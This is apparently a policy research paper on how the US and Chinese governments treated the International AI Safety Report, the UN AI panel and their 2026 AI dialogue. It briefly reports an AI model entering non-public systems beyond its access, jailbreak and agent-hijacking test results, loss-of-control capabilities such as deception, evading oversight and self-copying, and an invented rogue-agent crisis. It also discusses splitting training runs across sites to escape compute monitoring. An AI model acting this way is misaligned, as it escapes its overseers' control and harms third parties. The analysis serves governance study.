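Vance's speech, Lutnick's announcement and the Plan were the administration's main statements on AI risk in the first half of Trump's first year back, and none of them cites the Report. These statements represent only the executive branch. Members of Congress and the Congressional Research Service choose their own sources, so a citation from either would show that someone in Washington found the Report useful, but not that the administration did.

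### A missing name in February 2026

When the second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed in an interview that the United States had declined to back it. He said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version, which in practice meant keeping their country off the list of countries backing it. The Commerce Department did not respond when the interviewer asked about the decision.

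The list in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes all 29 of the other countries from the previous year's list. Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed, though each had good reasons to avoid annoying Trump. Britain, which had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, also stayed. Washington may well not have tried to persuade its allies to leave, but if it did, it failed completely.

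Many Americans also stayed involved. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation reviewed the draft, so the edition lost little American expertise. Even so, Bengio said that wider consensus was better for understanding AI.

### Objection or withdrawal

The United States might have objected to parts of the second edition, such as its sections on influence and manipulation, the labour market and loss of control, or its presentation of a Chinese government framework as one of the main new instruments for managing risk. The Action Plan had already directed the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

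But the second edition should have been easier for Trump's officials to accept than the first. The contents page of the 2025 edition shows about eight pages on bias and eleven on the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped both subjects in 2026. Two of the risks they kept, cyberattacks and biological weapons, were also priorities for CAISI.

If the rules for the first editions still applied, an American nominee who disliked a passage could also have asked for a footnote recording the disagreement. Refusing to be listed would then suggest a broader objection than a dispute over a few paragraphs. The Americans might instead have asked for large changes and failed to get them, but nobody outside the process can tell without seeing the comments.

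The other common explanation is that the administration was leaving international bodies in general. The timing fits well. In January 2026 the United States finished leaving the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. On 7 January Trump ordered officials to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, the climate panel that had helped inspire the Report. An official asked four weeks later to approve the American name on an "IPCC for AI" would have known that the White House was likely to refuse.

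The Delhi summit later that month supports this explanation only in part. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser and one of three officials who signed the Action Plan's introduction, led the American delegation. He told the summit that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" and complained that discussion at international meetings on the subject was still too fearful. The United States also opposed the UN Panel that month.

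Yet the Report does not govern anything, and the United States had not rejected every international statement on AI. Like China, it endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration, which was voluntary and largely about spreading the benefits of AI. Washington also kept attending international meetings, sending a White House adviser to a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. Tanner and colleagues report that she emphasised adoption and economic growth.

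A more specific explanation fits these facts better: the administration would join international texts that promoted the use of AI, but did not want to endorse an account of its dangers that other people controlled. This is consistent with Vance's remarks in Paris, the removal of "safety" from CAISI's name, and the decision to comment on the drafts but not appear in the final version. It could also be true even if nobody senior read the Report. A government gives up very little by being listed, but an official still has to approve it, and by early 2026 an official had little to gain inside the administration by approving a document with "AI Safety" in its title.

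The change of tone went beyond Washington. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how the G7 moved from early enthusiasm about AI to concern about safety and then back to messages about prosperity. But the other G7 members all remained on the Report's list, so a preference for talking about growth does not by itself explain the American decision.

### CAISI's tests and the order of June 2026

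American officials still wanted technical evidence when they declined to back the Report, but they wanted it to come from their own government.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on most of them, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. The largest differences were in security. When the testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

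These findings are more precise than the Report's, which summarises many studies and does not rank countries' models. They are also harder for Chinese officials to accept. Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI had also counted how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. A Chinese official could easily dismiss all of the findings as advertising for American companies, even those a Chinese engineer would want to know about.

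A Chinese laboratory could at least check the main results, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. Soviet seismologists had no such check in early 1959, when American negotiators asked them to accept new conclusions from explosions that only the Americans had recorded. Developers keep the weights of the leading American models secret, so China has no equivalent way to check what CAISI learns about those models.

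In June 2026 an executive order addressed the government's early access to frontier models. Officials with early access may know about a dangerous capability months before the Report can describe it. The Report depends mainly on published research and on what companies choose to disclose, so it can discuss a new model only after the developer has released some information about it. Bengio had to wait for such a disclosure before commenting on o3.

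Early access gives Washington a reason to neglect the Report, but it also makes a shared account more useful. If the United States ever had to persuade Beijing that a model was dangerous, it would have to either reveal its testers' findings or point to evidence that China already accepted. American officials may be reluctant to share test results, which can expose weaknesses in American systems and help people misuse them.

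### California

The Report had a clearer effect in Sacramento than in Washington. After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report used the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk and named it as the source. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had cited the Report so explicitly.

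The two documents also shared writers. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer were the lead writers in California. Bengio lists Bommasani as a writer of the 2025 edition, and both men wrote for the 2026 one. They did not need a government to bring the Report to their attention, so the citation is less surprising and somewhat weaker evidence that Californian officials had found the Report for themselves.

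The legislature then used the experts' work in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose opening findings refer to the expert group. Newsom signed the act in September 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains that the law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

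SB 53 covers a narrower set of harms than the Report, and a slightly different one from CAISI.

| Risk in the Report's 2026 edition | CAISI's stated priorities, June 2025 | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not named | Yes, as a model evading its developer's or user's control |
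| Influence and manipulation | Only through adversaries' AI systems | No |
| Job losses | No | No |

The law applies these terms only to very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage from one incident. The Report sets no such threshold, and SB 53 does not adopt its three categories. The Report's connection to the law is that the legislature cited the expert group, which had cited the Report. Legislators had been arguing about catastrophic risk from AI since before the first full edition, so they could have written much of SB 53 without the Report. Even so, the Report came closer to influencing binding rules in SB 53 than in any federal document of 2025.

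According to the German Marshall Fund, New York has a law similar to California's SB 53, which covers the safety practices of AI developers, and legislators in seven other states have introduced comparable bills. A bill modelled on SB 53 may include ideas from the Report even if its sponsors have not read it.

In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. Less than two months later, the Commerce Department, which had supplied both American nominees to the Report, did not respond to a reporter's question about the country's missing name.

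## July to December 2026: a UN assessment and direct US–China talks

In February 2026, the United States declined to back the Report and voted against appointing the members of a new United Nations panel with a similar task. But by September, the same administration had agreed to regular talks with Beijing on AI risks and to an emergency line of communication.

### The UN Panel

By the UN's count, 118 countries had no part in any influential international effort to govern AI. An advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 proposed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and a policy dialogue. Member states accepted both ideas in September 2024, and the General Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025 with resolution A/RES/79/325, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel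 on AI Released* (2026). The panel has a three-year remit, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and were chosen in a selection that covered 140 countries. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel's two Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs the research institute ZJ Lab, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are academics in computer science and linguistics. The American vote did not keep Americans off the panel, but it lets US officials say that their government never accepted the panel.

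Wang and Song are not among the Report's named China-based contributors. They are better known for cloud computing and for bringing new technology into industry. If they accept a passage on loss of control, that is probably slightly better evidence of Chinese expert opinion than agreement from Bengio's long-standing colleagues. It is unclear how much either shaped the text.

Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel released its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few months after it first met. The *Preliminary Report* chiefly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, at least as fast as in the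 February edition of the International AI Safety Report, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

The panel also reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. An understanding between the two governments would therefore cover about 90 per cent of that capacity.

The UN Panel differs from the Report in what it covers but, like the Report, makes no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues explain that the co-chairs feared recommendations would politicise the evidence.

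| | The Report, February 2026 edition | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | The British government, after the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Led by | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Covers in more depth | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and how individual developers manage them | Health, education, agriculture, the environment, human rights and child safety |
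| Leaves out | Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | Military AI and autonomous weapons |

In July, participants in a Brookings dialogue thought that different international forums were converging on the same AI risks, partly because of these two assessments. Both cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be, because Bengio leads both and the two groups probably read many of the same studies. Still, a Chinese official who is wary of a British-run assessment can now find most of the same risks in a UN document.

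The UN document is less useful on some of the most dangerous subjects, such as the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, which the panel lists among its gaps in evidence. The Report gives governments more detail on that risk. The panel published its executive summary in all the official UN languages, including Chinese, but its website has the full text only in English and French.

A week after publication, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of the idea. Guterres had already called the panel's work "independent science, drawn from every region", but his statement is not evidence of its independence.

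The panel's donors include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Fudan's account of the donors mentions neither the US nor the Chinese government. Fudan notes that a few rich countries and foundations pay for much of the work done in the name of poorer countries, but regards this as a realistic basis for cooperation. The lack of funding from either government should help the panel's standing with both, but it does not address concerns about the members' own ties to industry.

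### Geneva and Shanghai

The UN Panel presented its findings to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The top priority for governments was help with building their own AI capacity, while for most other groups it was safety.

The American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House, emphasised adoption, growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline, which is roughly what the panel offers. Tanner and colleagues do not describe a Chinese statement at the dialogue, but they report that CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, used another UN meeting in Geneva that week to invite organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models.

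Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the panel's findings within a day. Its article, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The article mostly summarised a press release, so it shows only that Xinhua was comfortable publicising the panel.

Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi had promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that autumn. The countries signed at the 2026 conference, where Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations. The figures may differ only because the 29 signatories include China.

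Chinese officials describe the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The Brookings participants were sceptical, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They thought the organisation offered more publicity than clear commitments. Several pointed out that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Tanner and colleagues mention no plan for the organisation to assess risks, so it does not compete with either the Report or the UN Panel.

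The United States was also gathering partners through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Several Brookings participants worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would divide the discussion of AI into two camps. They also doubted that the UN General Assembly could achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models.

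### Trade negotiators take up AI

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The dialogue would end a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The last official round of talks took place in May 2024, under Biden.

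Washington and Beijing described the purpose of the talks differently from the start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminals. In the same interview, reported in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he called China's AI industry very advanced but substantially behind America's. Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the dialogue should make AI contribute to human civilisation and the common welfare, as quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Experts could work on an aim as narrow as Bessent's, while Guo's left room for China's complaints about American chip controls.

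According to Fudan University, diplomats and science officials handled the 2024 round. In 2026 the trade teams took over the coordination, a practical choice because they met often and had a working relationship. Fudan expected the change to shift the talks towards trade questions, including export controls.

On the American side, another reason for Bessent to lead was that he was responsible for part of the country's own frontier AI policy as well as for trade with China. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. He put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge. The institute that houses CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was given only a consultative role, and the officials who knew most about testing models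 worked outside the Treasury.

Progress was slow over the summer. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 21 July that the two sides were planning talks for September, the first on AI under Trump. Around the start of September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* adds that both countries signed a set of principles for emerging technologies there, and that Bessent had "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a separate G20 finance meeting. Xinhua reported that on 7 September the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

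People who had followed earlier talks were cautious. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel recalls from his time as an American diplomat that past efforts turned into energetic airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, because the heads of leading AI companies in both countries had begun to speak openly about preparing for human-level AI. She still thought both governments needed to move quickly and decide what the dialogue was for.

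The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, led the American one. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence of its text, after the trade questions. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Neither account mentions a scientist or a technical paper. The Geneva delegations of 1958, by contrast, were mainly scientists.

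### One agreement in two vocabularies

Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit with Trump, which produced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own text on 26 September, Beijing time. The table draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

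| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials continued to use "artificial intelligence" in the September statement and later ones. Either the White House overstated the agreement or Beijing did not feel bound by it.

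The difference could matter for the incident channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Read literally, "SI incident" might exclude incidents involving most current models, which neither government can have wanted. The Report avoids this problem by defining "general-purpose AI", but neither government adopted the term.

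Both texts were also vague about how the channel would work. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Such a hotline is better suited to a nuclear alert than to a software failure, which engineers may need days to recognise and explain.

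OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American model had entered a system it should not have, but the system belonged to a third country and the known damage was small. Nothing in either text indicates whether Washington should report such a case to Beijing.

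The summit also produced an agreement on crisis communications between the two militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that on 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether a bilateral mechanism meant that China was moving towards the American model of AI governance. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. This would have been a natural moment to name the UN Panel as a source of shared evidence, but neither this account nor Xinhua's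 *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he did.

### What the November round was meant to settle

The most detailed public agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests three:

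- **A shared scale of risk.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- **Rules for reporting incidents.** They would settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report.
- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

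Yuyuan Tantian argues that further coordination is impossible if the two governments define "major risk" differently. It also points out that without reports, nobody can build a record of cases that shows how the risks develop. Setting a scale of risk is partly a scientific question, and the Report and the UN Panel had both published relevant material, but Yuyuan Tantian mentions neither. Its commentary is not an official negotiating document, so Chinese officials could drop any of these items without explanation.

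Beijing disclosed little else. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning referred the question to the "competent authorities", without naming them, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The question showed some confusion, because both governments' texts had called the November meeting the next one, which implies that they counted the New York talks as the first.

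Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said that the Shenzhen summit later that month would advance the dialogue and that a direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

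This was the closest either government came to proposing technical work. Exchanging test methods would require engineers, and methods are probably less sensitive than test results for particular models. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise thought cooperation might start with limited technical information that gives away no secrets. But Bessent spoke of swapping practices each country already has. The Conference of Experts had gone further, since its members had to write one set of conclusions together.

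China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and asked both sides to put cooperation first and manage their differences, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). In an editorial two days later, China Daily favoured dialogue as a way to control risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

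A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date for the dialogue, who would staff the channel, or a threshold for using it. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel could make this less likely by letting officials ask what had happened, but they would still need a reason to believe the answer.

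### Shenzhen and the missing round

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes.

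The next day Bessent was more concrete, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had said more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described might cover far more weapons and operations.

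The scope of the military agreement Bessent described is uncertain. In the same interview, he referred first to "any military decisions" and then only to major military operations. A small drone strike might fall under the first description but not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting says Xi asked for human control in general terms and does not mention a military agreement. The agreement may well exist, but Bessent is the only public source for its contents. Military AI is outside the UN Panel's remit, so the panel could not help the two governments define the agreement's scope.

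None of these accounts of the summit reports a round of the AI dialogue. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two countries' new Board of Trade, another product of the 2026 summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that meeting within a week. If officials had met formally on AI, they could easily have issued a similar notice, though they might have preferred to keep the meeting quiet.

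Public reports up to 24 November do not establish that the November round took place or who attended. Bessent's speech could suggest that the conversation in Shenzhen was that round, but on 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The caption accompanied Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary which proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The round could still have happened in the last week of November.

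The same reports also mention no scientific basis for the talks. In these reports' accounts of the New York meeting, the September texts, Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit, neither government cites the Report or the UN Panel or proposes a joint technical study. By the measure of standing used here, the Report had no public standing with either side's negotiators. Officials may have used it privately as background for the definitions they still had to agree on. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

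## Could the Report do what the 1958 study did?

In 1958 scientists at the Geneva Conference of Experts worked out how to detect nuclear tests before diplomats began negotiating. In 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to warn each other of AI incidents before settling what evidence would show that one had happened. The International AI Safety Report already covers much of the relevant science, so it is an obvious candidate to define that evidence. The table compares the Report with the Conference on six features that either made the Geneva findings usable or caused trouble later because they were missing.

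### Six tests

| Test | Conference of Experts, 1958 | The Report, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rival governments commission it jointly? | Yes, by an exchange of letters | No. Britain commissioned it, with both among its early supporters |
| Did the participants carry their governments' authority? | Partly. Both governments adopted the findings afterwards | No. Nominees only advise, and the United States had none listed |
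| Was the question narrow? | Yes: how to detect nuclear tests | No: the capabilities, risks and management of general-purpose AI |
| Could both sides check the data? | Partly. The only underground nuclear test was American | Partly. The studies are mostly public, but company data are not |
| Could diplomats write the answer into an agreement? | Yes: numbers of posts, spacing, inspections | Only some definitions |
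| Was there a way to revise it? | No | Yes: new editions and Key Updates |

Eisenhower and Khrushchev arranged the 1958 study between themselves, so neither could later call it the other side's document. China and the United States supported the plan for the Report at Bletchley along with more than two dozen other countries, so either can withdraw without breaking a promise to the other. The American administration that supported the plan has also since left office.

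The test of authority is not entirely clear-cut, because the 1958 findings gained their authority only after the study. Washington had insisted beforehand that an agreement among the scientists would commit it to nothing, but Eisenhower later offered to negotiate on the basis of the findings. Trump and Xi could give the Report authority in the same way by telling their officials to use its definitions. However, they would be adopting a text for which almost nobody has taken responsibility. Although Bengio is responsible for it as Chair, the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any individual writer or adviser. An American negotiator therefore could not hold China's own nominee to anything in it.

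The 1958 scientists finished in about seven weeks, probably because their question was narrow. They had one kind of event to detect and four main methods to assess. The Report covers subjects from scams to the labour market, and it says expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". Governments need a broad survey when they do not know which danger will arrive first, but engineers could not use it as a specification.

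The Report gives its readers about as much access to data as the Geneva study did. A researcher in Beijing can read most of the papers it cites, and the UK government's rules make the drafting process public except where confidentiality or security classification prevents it. But the section on cyberattacks relies heavily on what AI companies disclose about their own systems. In November 2025, for example, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. A Chinese official can read that claim but cannot see the logs behind it. Soviet seismologists were in much the same position when the Americans brought them the Hardtack II results.

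Diplomats could have copied the Geneva system almost directly into a treaty, but the Report makes no recommendations, so they would have to use its definitions instead. The most promising are in a table of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, evading oversight and copying oneself to new computers. The Report defines each capability by what a system observably does, without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious. Inspectors from two countries could apply these definitions, but they would still lack a threshold, because experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would be dangerous or at what level.

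The Report is clearly ahead of the 1958 study on only one test, revision. The 1958 scientists had no agreed procedure for changing their estimates, so new American data looked like an attempt to back out. The lack of a procedure mattered because by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard that governments had wanted in 1963. The Report replaces its findings with every edition, and nobody accuses Bengio of bad faith. But revising it is easy partly because nothing depends on it. If a treaty quoted a figure from one edition, changing that figure in the next would reopen the treaty.

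### An illustrative crisis

The following case is invented. Beijing reports over the incident channel that an AI agent running in a data centre in Virginia has broken into a Chinese port operator's network. The American company that started the agent tells Washington that the agent no longer responds to commands and has rented more servers under a false name. Chinese officials want to know within hours whether they are under attack.

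| Dispute | What the Report's text settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: who was running the agent? | Nothing | Everything, since a general review cannot trace one intrusion |
| Severity: has anyone really lost control? | A good deal: a definition and a list of things to check | How much cost or delay counts as "extremely costly" |
| Intent: was it an attack, an accident or a hijacking? | The possible causes | Which one applies |
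| Recurrence: will it happen again? | Only that the relevant abilities are improving | How soon, how often and with which models |

The Report would help officials most in judging how severe the incident is. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and treat lesser failures as reliability problems. If the companies renting out the servers can switch them off, this incident is a reliability problem. The section on loss of control also lists three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it touches are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Officials in both capitals could ask the company about all three the same afternoon.

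Intent is harder to establish, because the same edition describes several ways an agent might end up inside the port's network. Somebody may have told it to go there. Its developer may have given it a goal that was a poor substitute for the intended one, or it may have learned the wrong lesson from its training. An outsider may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in a web page. Someone may also have tampered with it during development, although researchers disagree about whether security measures would prevent this. A Chinese official who knows this list is less likely to assume an attack, but an American agency that had ordered one could also use the list as an excuse.

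Parts of the text could make matters worse. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack from start to finish, and that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But the UN Panel found in September that the main conditions for loss of control had come together in a real incident that summer. An official who still took the reassuring February statements as current in December could reach the more dangerous conclusion that a person must be helping the agent, and the obvious suspect would be American intelligence.

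The Report gives little help with recurrence. It notes in its section on reliability that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, which would be a good reason to check the company's other customers immediately. Bengio and colleagues also concede that there is too little evidence to tell whether behaviour in today's tests will carry over to serious loss of control.

The company holds most of the evidence that would settle the case: the agent's instructions, its activity logs and the exact version of the model. Geneva's scientists faced a similar problem with underground tests, because instruments could raise a suspicion but confirming it required a site visit. An AI equivalent of an inspection would be an agreed procedure for handing over logs that the other side could trust. The Report, as a literature review, cannot provide that procedure.

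### A question as narrow as the one in 1958

The Geneva scientists did so well at first because governments had asked them something that measurements could partly answer. A comparable question about AI would be:

*What is the smallest undeclared training run that monitors could detect before it finished, by what means, with what probability, and with how many false alarms a year?*

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement for which this would be the central technical question. China and the United States would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and neither could carry out a large run in secret. The purpose is only to warn the other side, so neither would have to stop developing AI. Chip inventories, power use and tamper-evident records from data centres would take the place of seismographs.

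Scientists could make real progress on this. The amount of computation in a run is roughly

computation = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds.

A training run at a hypothetical threshold of 10²⁶ operations, using chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with 29,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling draw about a kilowatt, the site uses 29 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a developer who splits the work equally between ten sites needs only 2,900 chips and 2.9 megawatts at each, and these sites look much more like ordinary data centres. The experts would have to say how well monitors could add up the computing done across separate sites.

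False alarms would matter as much as missed runs. If monitors watched 1,000 large clusters and had a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly flagging each one, they would raise about 20 false alarms a year. The 1958 scientists estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year could pass for five-kiloton explosions, so 20 false alarms would match the bottom of their range. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* converted that range to two to eight earthquakes a month, and one side might have to treat each of them as an attempt to cheat.

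The governments would have to choose how many false alarms or missed runs to tolerate, since they could not calculate the right number. Daley compares this choice to the 1963 dispute over inspection quotas and expects the same fight over computing thresholds. Opponents would present every imaginable method of evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

AI monitoring also poses a new problem, or at least a more serious form of an old one. Records detailed enough to show that a cluster stayed under the limit may also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and how a leading laboratory organises its work. If a government responds by sharing less, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can verify exactly what the inspectors learned, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against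 a hostile state.

A threshold on training computation would also become outdated, whereas a kiloton measured the same explosive yield in 1963 as in 1958. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly improve through refinement after the initial training and through extra computing power during use. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed, a model that once required 2 × 10²⁶ operations would fall to the threshold while remaining equally capable.

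The exercise also depends on both governments wanting a warning system. Daley thinks they might if neither expects a small lead to last. A government that expects a decisive victory has much less reason to show its rival how close it is to winning.

### Western authorship and legitimacy

A Chinese official who does not want to accept a finding can point out that a Western government commissioned the Report, a Canadian chairs it, and only about 4 per cent of its listed contributors work in mainland China. These facts do not make the finding false, but research on scientific advice suggests that they could prevent people from using it.

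*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines why decision-makers act on some assessments and ignore others. It concludes that the information must seem scientifically sound (credible), relevant to a decision somebody faces (salient), and produced by a fair process that took the user's concerns into account (legitimate). A serious shortfall in any one of these can be enough for people to ignore the work. For example, the countries in the UN's biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that did not interest them. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that too few of its scientists came from countries like theirs.

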